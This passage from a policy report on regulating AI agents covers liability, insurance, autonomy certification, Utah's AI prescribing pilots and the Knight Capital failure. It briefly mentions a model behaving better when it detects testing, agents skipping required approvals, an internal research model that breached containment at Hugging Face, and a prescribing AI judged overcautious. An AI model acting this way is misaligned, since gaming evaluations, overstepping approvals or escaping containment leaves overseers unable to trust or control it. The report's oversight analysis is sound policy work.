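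The CMA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator, Ofcom. In March the forum published *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper meant to inform debate rather than set policy. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the paper calls for auditable records and for people to do more than rubber-stamp significant decisions. The law firm adds that the paper doesn't cover contractual issues, on which much of the ticket dispute would depend.

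On 30 October the regulators issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. In *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, says its message is that the law still applies to AI agents, not least to the companies that offer them to consumers. Under the CMA's guidance, a company can't defend itself by arguing that its agent made the decision. But the company must already have had a duty, and neither the ticket seller nor the bank deployed this agent.

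On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers about their work on personal agents and what they expect from the firms launching them (DRCF, 2026). Some firms had come to them early, but engagement had "not been consistently early or open", according to the passage Loosemore quotes. He complains that ministers have published no equivalent position on agents that use public services on people's behalf. An agent that makes a mistake on a benefits claim could harm its user far more than one that buys too many tickets.

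The FCA followed on 24 November with its own expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits and has given firms examples of good and poor practice, O’Hanlon reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

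The concert-goer's options in a dispute could depend on whether the agent company needs FCA authorisation. Customers of regulated financial firms can generally take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Without that option, she may have to go to court over the £1,800. A company whose agent only types her card number into a shop's website may not be providing a regulated payment service, so companies whose services are close to being regulated have an incentive to keep them unregulated.

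The regulators' documents establish that a business can't avoid responsibility by using an agent, but not whether her standing permission authorised all ten payments or how the agent company and the model developer should share the cost. *Agentic AI and consumers* acknowledges that agents raise new questions about accountability and about whether current protections are adequate.

### Harm without proof of fault in the EU

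The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for some kinds of harm. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products companies put on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person need only prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

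A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Proving that an AI agent is defective could still be hard, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

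The kind of harm determines whether any of this applies. In each example below, assume that a defect in the agent caused the harm.

| What the agent does | Harm to a consumer | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off the heating in winter, so a pipe bursts | Damage to the home | Yes |
| Orders the wrong dose of a medicine | Physical injury | Yes |
| Permanently deletes family photos | Loss of personal data | Yes |
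| Permanently deletes a freelancer's client files | Loss of data used for work | No |
| Buys nine unwanted tickets | Lost money only | No |

Financial loss counts if it follows from a harm the directive covers. For example, someone hospitalised by the wrong medicine can claim lost wages. Lost money alone doesn't count, nor does a breach of privacy. Companies can't use contracts to exclude their liability under the directive, so terms like JPMorgan's would be useless against a claim for injury. Such terms still matter for the losses a shopping agent is most likely to cause.

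One reason to treat lost money differently is that a single fault can cause so many losses. A faulty update could make an agent overpay by a few pounds on millions of purchases, and the manufacturer would owe compensation for all of them, however careful it had been. Legislators have traditionally left such losses to contract law, where the parties can agree who takes the risk and adjust the price. That works reasonably well between two companies, but a consumer who clicks "accept" on an agent's terms hasn't negotiated them.

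The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, but withdrew it in 2025. Someone in Paris who ended up with ten tickets would therefore rely mainly on French contract and consumer law. The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't bind the UK, whose own product liability law also excludes purely financial loss.

### Insurance for agents' mistakes

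The concert-goer's home insurance almost certainly doesn't cover tickets she bought by accident. The agent company may have professional liability insurance, but this usually pays only if the company is legally responsible, so it won't help her if she has no legal claim.

Some insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harm from advertising, so they wouldn't normally have paid for the extra tickets anyway. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is more relevant because it can remove coverage for claims involving AI from professional liability policies too.

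Other insurers see a market in covering AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. The insurer decides whether to pay by comparing the tool's performance with an initial assessment. The cover could protect a company whose agent gets worse after an update, but it may not apply to a duplicate order if the agent has always made such mistakes at about the same rate.

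An agent company could also promise to refund purchases that its agent gets wrong. If one purchase in 10,000 led to a loss of £1,800, refunds would cost an average of 18p per purchase. The company could add that to its price, and it would have a good reason to reduce mistakes. It would need a reliable record of what each customer asked for, so that it could refuse refunds to customers who change their minds and blame the agent.

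## Proposals to certify how autonomously an agent may act

In 2025, researchers and campaigners proposed schemes in which an outside body would test an agent and certify how far it may act alone. An insurer that covers the agent's mistakes, or a bank that processes its payments, could then check what the agent can do without asking anyone. Companies can now buy a private certificate for an agent, but US law doesn't generally require one.

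### Five levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capabilities and tools. For example, a developer could let an agent that can use only a calculator run all day unsupervised, but make one with access to a bank account ask before every step.

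The five levels take their names from the user's role. Suppose a lawyer has an agent for her email.

| Level | Lawyer's role | What the agent does | How she controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests wording or summarises a thread when she asks | She plans, writes and sends everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts some replies while she writes others | She can edit or take over any draft |
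| 3 | Consultant | Plans how to clear the inbox and does the work, asking about her priorities | She can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Handles the inbox alone, but stops for a password or before sending a contract | She approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Handles everything, including problems it runs into | She can read the log or switch it off |

Level 4 requires prior approval for selected actions. Level 5 is a minimal form of supervision by exception, because a person can intervene only by stopping the agent completely. The boundary between them depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues admit this may be hard. If a Level 4 agent mistakes a settlement offer for routine mail, it will send the offer without asking for approval.

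The "user" in this scheme can also be another AI agent. A level 4 email agent could therefore get its approvals from a second agent, and the lawyer might never see them. A certificate meant to reassure her clients would need to specify that the approver is a person.

The levels are also a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn it by itself, if the user can approve with a click.

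### The autonomy certificate

The proposed certificate is a digital document that gives the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. It applies to a particular combination of model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. The developer would store it with the agent's other technical details, so that outside developers and their agents could read it.

A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a private company could issue certificates. The developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which uses evidence to argue that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

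Under the proposal, a certificate would lapse when a change to the agent or its environment, such as a new tool for editing a database, could alter how the agent deals with its user. The developer would then have to apply again, though a minor update could get a quicker review. Certificates would have no fixed expiry date.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, then offers advice, and gets steadily more involved until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its level. Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so the tester can save money by starting at the expected level.

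This method can misjudge an agent that needs help but doesn't ask for it. Suppose the email agent sends replies without permission and half of them are wrong. It would fail the first round and so miss level 5, even though nothing stops it from acting alone. A certifier most needs to catch this kind of agent, so the private tests would have to count every action the agent took without permission, even in tasks it failed.

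### The Autonomy Passport

In *AI Agents* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, proposes that Congress require companies to register agents with advanced capabilities before releasing them. These capabilities include handling money, controlling devices and running code. The federal register, which it calls an Autonomy Passport, would record what each agent can do, where it may operate, how the company tested it for safety and whom to contact in an emergency.

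After release, digital guardrails would limit these agents to actions approved in advance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US networks, could quickly suspend a deployment that caused problems. A professional, such as a doctor or grid engineer, would have to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure.

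The passport is simpler to administer than a certificate of autonomy because it depends on what an agent can do, which is easier to establish than how often it will ask for human input. But many agents, including ordinary programming assistants, can now run code. If all of them had to register, CISA would have little idea which ones to worry about.

A duty to register agents before release would also not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had built that model for internal research. To cover such cases, the duty would have to start when a company first runs a dangerous agent, even in a test.

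### Private certificates and official standards

The main private scheme for agents is AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and reliability, according to the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The first accredited auditor was the firm Schellman, and the British standards body BSI now offers audits too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

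Sensiba, another firm that audits for the scheme, says an auditor must review the agent's code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company whose customer service agent is certified. An AIUC-1 certificate shows that the agent has passed tests for problems such as unauthorised actions, but it doesn't assign a level of autonomy. A buyer would have to ask separately when the agent needs a person's approval.

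The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't certify agents. In February 2026 it began work on industry-led standards, open protocols and research into agents' security and identity, according to its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or test advanced agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. If OpenAI had done this properly in early July, it might have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion.

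NIST is also publishing a series on how to identify agents and control their access, including Booth's (2026) post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Certificates depend on this work because a bank that reads one needs to know that the agent presenting it is the one that was tested. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents (PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026)).

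### Laws on independent verification

US legislators have mostly worked on who may audit AI, and only a few measures concern agents specifically.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Makes large AI developers hire independent auditors | Signed 6 July 2026. Most provisions start on 1 January 2027, audits later |
| California SB 813 | Sets criteria for independent verification organisations, which companies may choose to use | Signed 9 September 2026, effective 1 January 2027 |
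| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars others from audits needed to comply with state law | Signed 9 September 2026. The bar starts on 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Sets up a voluntary verification pilot | Legislature passed it in May 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 | Orders a study of verification organisations | Enacted in 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Would have the federal government license the verifiers that large developers hire | Discussion draft |
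| AI AGENT Act | Would register companies whose agents act for users on large platforms | Discussion draft, 29 June 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Would have NIST write standards for deploying agents securely | Announced 3 September 2026 |

The Illinois law was the only US AI law requiring outside audits as of July, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditors must be independent and have access to all the material they need. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the act covers catastrophic risks from advanced models, so the builder of an ordinary email agent wouldn't need an audit.

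California's SB 813 became much weaker before it passed. Amendments in August removed a state safety commission and a plan for state-written standards. The state will decide who is fit to verify AI systems, but the amendments made clear that no developer or deployer has to use a verifier. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the amendments. It still opposed the bill and its companion, AB 1405, arguing that California was acting before national and international standards were ready, while OpenAI supported both (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects required audits to follow.

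The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a draft by Senator Mark Warner, is the measure closest to a licence for everyday agents. It covers agents acting for users on platforms with more than 50 million US customers. A company would have to register with the FTC before its agent could use a platform's interface, and the FTC could let the company self-certify to register. The FTC or a certification body it recognises would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent could apparently be in use for almost six months before anyone checked it.

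Warner's draft would make certification optional. A certified agent would be presumed to meet its legal duties, such as keeping records and taking reasonable care, unless the FTC proved otherwise. The FTC could also deregister a company that broke the rules, and platforms could turn away agents from unregistered companies.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year to write its standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors bidding for new contracts to meet them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

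### An agent that changes after the test

Suppose a certifier places the lawyer's email agent at level 4. A month later, the builder switches to a new model and adds a tool for deleting messages, and the lawyer tells the agent to stop asking her about routine contracts. Any of these changes could affect what the agent does without permission. Each could also invalidate the proposed certificate, which covers a specific model, set of prompts and set of tools. Recertifying the agent after each change would keep the certificate accurate but would be expensive, and no certifier could test every user's instructions.

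A quicker review for minor updates helps only if someone can tell which updates are minor. Changing "ask me" to "tell me" in an agent's instructions could remove the approval step, while a new model might make little difference.

It may be better to retest an agent when someone changes the limits enforced outside the model. If the mail server won't send a contract until a lawyer presses a button that the agent can't reach, the approval step still works after a model change or a careless prompt. The certifier would need to retest only if somebody changed the server's rule or gave the agent another way to send mail. This works for things that ordinary software can recognise, such as an outside address or an attachment, but not for judging whether a message is consequential.

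An agent's settings cause a similar problem, because a certificate has to state the highest level of autonomy the agent can reach. Claude Code, for example, can ask before each action or run with full automatic approval. The builder of an agent like this would have to accept a level 5 certificate or remove the automatic mode.

AIUC-1 relies partly on testing every three months. This will catch some unreported changes, but a builder that replaces its model the day after a test could sell an untested version until the next one. A certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, lasts three years with annual checks (Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*). It can remain valid through several changes of model because it covers the company's procedures, but for the same reason a buyer can learn little from it about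 any one agent. The EU's conformity assessment has the same problem with agents that change over time.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

A certifier can test only a sample of what an agent will do. Suppose the email agent wrongly skips the approval step once in every 1,000 emails. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, its chance of passing 300 tests without a mistake is $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%. With 3,000 tests the chance falls to 5%, so the thousands of prompts in AIUC-1 are an advantage.

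It is harder to make the tests resemble real use. The lawyer's clients will send messages that no tester thought of, and a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. A tester reads each request, but a busy lawyer may approve requests without reading them, a problem that Feng and colleagues leave open. The agent would still qualify for its level 4 certificate, even though her email would go out much as it would at level 5.

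Monitoring can catch some of the problems that tests miss. AI Frontiers proposes "model deployment cards" that report how agents behave after release, along with IDs for tracing harm to whoever is responsible. AIUC-1 already requires companies to monitor their systems and flag high-risk outputs for human review (CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*). For an autonomy certificate, the most useful figure would be how often an agent acted without an approval it should have obtained. The company has a reason to undercount, so the certifier would need access to the logs.

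Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* argues that too little is known about agents' effects to justify prescriptive rules, and that policymakers should start with controlled trials. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 widely used agents, also found no clear answers to basic questions such as how developers evaluate their agents. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to require a certificate for every email agent yet. It is a weaker reason to delay certifying agents that can move large sums, because much of the missing evidence would come from other people losing money.

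### Who pays the certifier

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The company seeking a certificate chooses and pays its auditor. As Zeltser points out, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what to submit. It could get a cautious version certified and sell a more autonomous one, and a buyer would have to read the report closely to notice.

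Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. AIUC's staff also help applicants fix problems before the audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. One of Anthropic's founders has invested in AIUC (Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*), which could create a conflict of interest when AIUC tests agents built on Claude or a competitor's model.

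AIUC answers that insurance gives it a reason to be strict. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani discussed this with an auditor from Schellman on Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1*, which describes the tester as having "skin in the game". The argument is sound for losses that the insurance covers, but it doesn't apply if the customer never bought a policy or if the agent harms people in ways the policy excludes. AIUC offers the insurance through Lloyd's of London, so its incentive to be strict also depends on how much of each loss it bears itself.

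Accreditation is another possible safeguard, since an outside body can check the certifier and withdraw the certifier's accreditation. Bodies that certify companies under ISO 42001 already have rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest and competence (iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*). AIUC, by contrast, accredits its own auditors.

Warner's draft would bar the FTC from recognising a certifier that is owned or controlled by a single agent company or large platform, or that gets most of its revenue from one. This would prevent the worst conflicts, but a certifier paid equally by four agent companies would still qualify. Under the Great American AI Act, the government would license verifiers, but developers would still hire them. A regulator could remove most of the incentive to please clients by assigning verifiers to developers and collecting the fees itself.

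### The agent, its maker or its operator

Misra (2024), in *Licensing AI Agents*, argues that agents working in medicine, law and finance should be licensed as human professionals are. A medical agent would have to pass tests designed by medical boards and recertify periodically, and a licensed doctor would supervise it and remain responsible. Licensing the agent checks the system that does the work, as Utah does when it authorises particular AI systems to prescribe. Withdrawing one licence could also stop every copy of the agent. But medical licences work partly because doctors fear losing their careers, and that deterrent does not apply to software.

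The passport would also cover individual agents, though the company releasing an agent would have to register it. Warner's draft would instead register the company, which can fix a fault, warn its customers and pay a fine. A pattern of violations by any of its agents would count against the company. Deregistration would remove all the company's agents, including the safe ones, from the large platforms, so the FTC might hesitate to use it against a company with millions of customers. Fines would be easier to impose, and the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation. The draft also treats people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist with an open model would have to register with the FTC, as OpenAI would.

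Licensing the operator makes sense when the work needs expertise and the operator can use it. Financial regulators already require some staff involved in automated trading to register personally. At level 2, the lawyer can correct every draft, so her licence to practise law gives her clients decent protection. At level 5, she can only read the log and switch the agent off, so licensing her would mean testing skills she cannot use. The more autonomous the agent, the stronger the case for putting the duties on its maker. A regulator could register the maker at every level, certify each version from level 4 upwards, and require a licensed operator only where the operator can still change what the agent does.

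## Utah's AI prescribing pilots and oversight that loosens in stages

Utah is letting AI systems do some of the prescribing that state law normally reserves for licensed clinicians. At first a doctor approves everything the system prescribes, and oversight loosens if the system's record is good enough. Doctronic's AI has handled renewals of nearly 200 common medications since January 2026, and Nolla Health's AI has issued new acne prescriptions since 5 October.

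### What the two systems do

A Doctronic patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The AI checks this against an electronic prescription network, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent lab tests and whether the drug is working. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't change the dose or start a new drug. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it must pass the patient to a physician. The AI can renew blood thinners, antidepressants and birth control, but not controlled substances or injections.

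Nolla's patients pay for a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photos of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI assesses the acne and chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. Nolla's AI has the harder task because it must diagnose, but a mistake with one of Doctronic's blood thinners could do far more damage than the wrong acne cream.

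### How the state suspends its own rules

A 2024 law created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office), which can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign. An agreement leaves the law as it is, but the agency promises not to enforce certain rules against the company for up to 12 months. The AI office can extend the agreement twice.

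The state and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the text is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In it, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, though Doctronic must log every decision.

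The division also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if that doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched". The standards still exist, but the promise gives these doctors less reason to fear losing their licences.

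In return, Doctronic must tell patients they are dealing with AI, explain how to complain to the state, and report every month. The AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

Utah can't waive federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's case. That signal offers less protection than formal approval because the agency could change its mind.

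### Nolla's three stages

Nolla and the state describe the stages differently.

| Stage | Nolla's version | State's version | What the physician has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription | Catch mistakes before the patient gets the drug |
| 2 | The AI prescribes alone, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review its decisions weekly | Find mistakes quickly enough to contact the patient |
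| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions every month | Notice patterns from a fraction of the cases |

Accounts also differ on whether the second stage ends at the 500th patient or covers 500 more.

In Nolla's version, the move from one stage to the next depends only on the number of patients, while in the state's it also depends on the AI's performance. Before the AI can prescribe alone, physicians must have agreed with it at least 95% of the time. It must also never have missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to refuse or refer the patient. If agreement were only 93% after 100 patients, physicians would have to keep approving every prescription.

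The company must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. Physicians then go back to approving everything the AI prescribes. This is sensible, but it depends on someone finding out about the problem. A patient whose skin reacts badly might stop using the cream and never tell Nolla, although the weekly check-ins should help.

### What an error-free trial proves

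As with the email agent's tests, if an AI makes serious errors at a rate of $p$, its chance of making none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 cases pass without a serious error, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%. With 500 such cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%. The true rate could be much lower, but the trial can't show that. If Nolla went on to treat 10,000 people, a 3% rate would mean 300 serious errors.

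An error that occurs once in 200 cases has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 100 ($0.995^{100}$) and about an 8% chance of not appearing through 500, so the second stage is much more likely than the first to reveal it. The second stage is also riskier, because the physician sees the errors only after the AI has issued the prescriptions.

The calculation assumes that physicians recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, 100 cases with no detected errors are consistent with an error rate of about 6%. Physicians may well catch fewer errors as they get used to approving.

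It also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones. Doctronic's agreement originally required physicians to check renewals in advance for only the first 250 patients. Across 191 drugs, that is little more than one patient per drug, so a dangerous mistake with one particular blood thinner would probably never have come up. The AI office now requires 250 checked prescriptions in each group of medications before the AI can renew that group on its own. This is a big improvement, though 250 prescriptions without an error still allow for an error rate of about 1.2% within the group.

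Sampling in the last stage can find a recurring problem, but slowly. If an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets one in 200 wrong, it makes about five errors a month, and a 10% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Finding the first error would take two and a half months on average, by which time about a dozen patients would have received a wrong prescription.

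### Results so far

The state has published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, during which physicians checked every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review its recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the rest. Physicians judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about six renewals that the first physician questioned and made about nine referrals that physicians thought overly cautious.

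A second physician reviewed the cases that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of all cases. That figure is slightly inflated, because the second physician could overturn an objection but did not review the renewals that the first had approved. The choice of figure matters because Utah sets a 95% test for Nolla, which 97% would pass and 91% would fail.

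Both figures also measure agreement based on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the AI and the physician could agree on the same wrong answer. Access to the patient's full health record would reduce this risk, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make such access a condition of the pilot.

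After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with physicians as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the AI office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. These results are mildly encouraging, but the sample was small and the company's own physicians did the reviewing, so the independent review the state has started will be more informative.

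Nolla's pilot is too new to have comparable results. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier real-world cases.

### Who answers for a wrong prescription

Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the agreements leave patients free to sue, so an injured patient could sue the physician, the company or both. Suing the physician may be difficult if the physician never saw the case. Under negligence law, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to let the AI prescribe in the physician's name after the system had passed the state's tests.

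It's also unclear whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, which the company calls the first policy of its kind, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in January. The AI office now requires every company in its prescribing pilots to have such insurance or self-insure before enrolling patients, and forbids broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm. Self-insurance is the weak part of this rule, because a patient harmed by a start-up that ran out of money would depend on the physician's own insurance. The state is better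 protected, because Doctronic agreed to hold state regulators harmless from claims arising from the pilot.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's pilot to stop immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without that decision may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

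The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician still reviewed every renewal. It added that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals, and that the board's role was advisory. The main argument is sound for the first phase, but the board objected largely to what would happen once doctors stopped approving renewals in advance.

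The state has since set up a working group with the board, and Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, says board members helped develop Nolla's pilot.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued that an AI's agreement with physicians doesn't by itself show that it is safe to work alone. The College opposes autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically important problems. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight.

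The best argument for the pilots is that ordinary care also fails patients. Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. For patients who would otherwise get a hurried renewal or run out of blood pressure tablets, an imperfect AI could still be an improvement. Testing this would require comparing the AI's patients with similar patients who renew in the usual way, on outcomes such as missed doses and hospital admissions. The AI office has left most measures of benefit until later phases and says it doesn't yet have robust evidence.

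### Widening permission by performance

Utah can narrow permissions that depend on a record as well as expand them. It has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which is in some headache medicines.

This method is more flexible than a single certificate issued before release, but it works only if the record comes from the same system doing the same task. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found it too cautious. The AI office says that making the system less cautious would eventually improve access to care, but that the office isn't in a hurry.

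The pilots may also expand. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, while Nolla is exploring birth control, and its medical adviser would like to treat patients as young as 13. A good record with acne creams is poor evidence that an AI would flag a patient whose migraines make certain contraceptive pills dangerous, so each extension should start again at the first stage of oversight.

Each stage should last longer when an error could do more harm. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, a company needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. To show that they occur in fewer than one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Nolla's stages are therefore reasonable for acne creams, but would be far too short for a drug that could kill someone if the AI made a mistake.

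## Registered staff and hard limits in automated trading

Utah's pilots rely on physicians having time to read what the AI prescribes. Automated trading is too fast for anyone to check each order, so financial regulators require firms to build limits into the software and to have people who can stop it. Most trading programs follow fixed rules and aren't AI agents, but they spend money without a person approving each order.

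### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the router sent millions of unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

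The fault dated back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would no longer stop when the order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

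On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly while the eighth kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. Staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

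In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones.

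### Limits that no software enforced

Knight checked orders for mistakes before they reached SMARS, its order router, but had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have revealed the problem.

It had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. On average, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block could have stopped the trading almost immediately.

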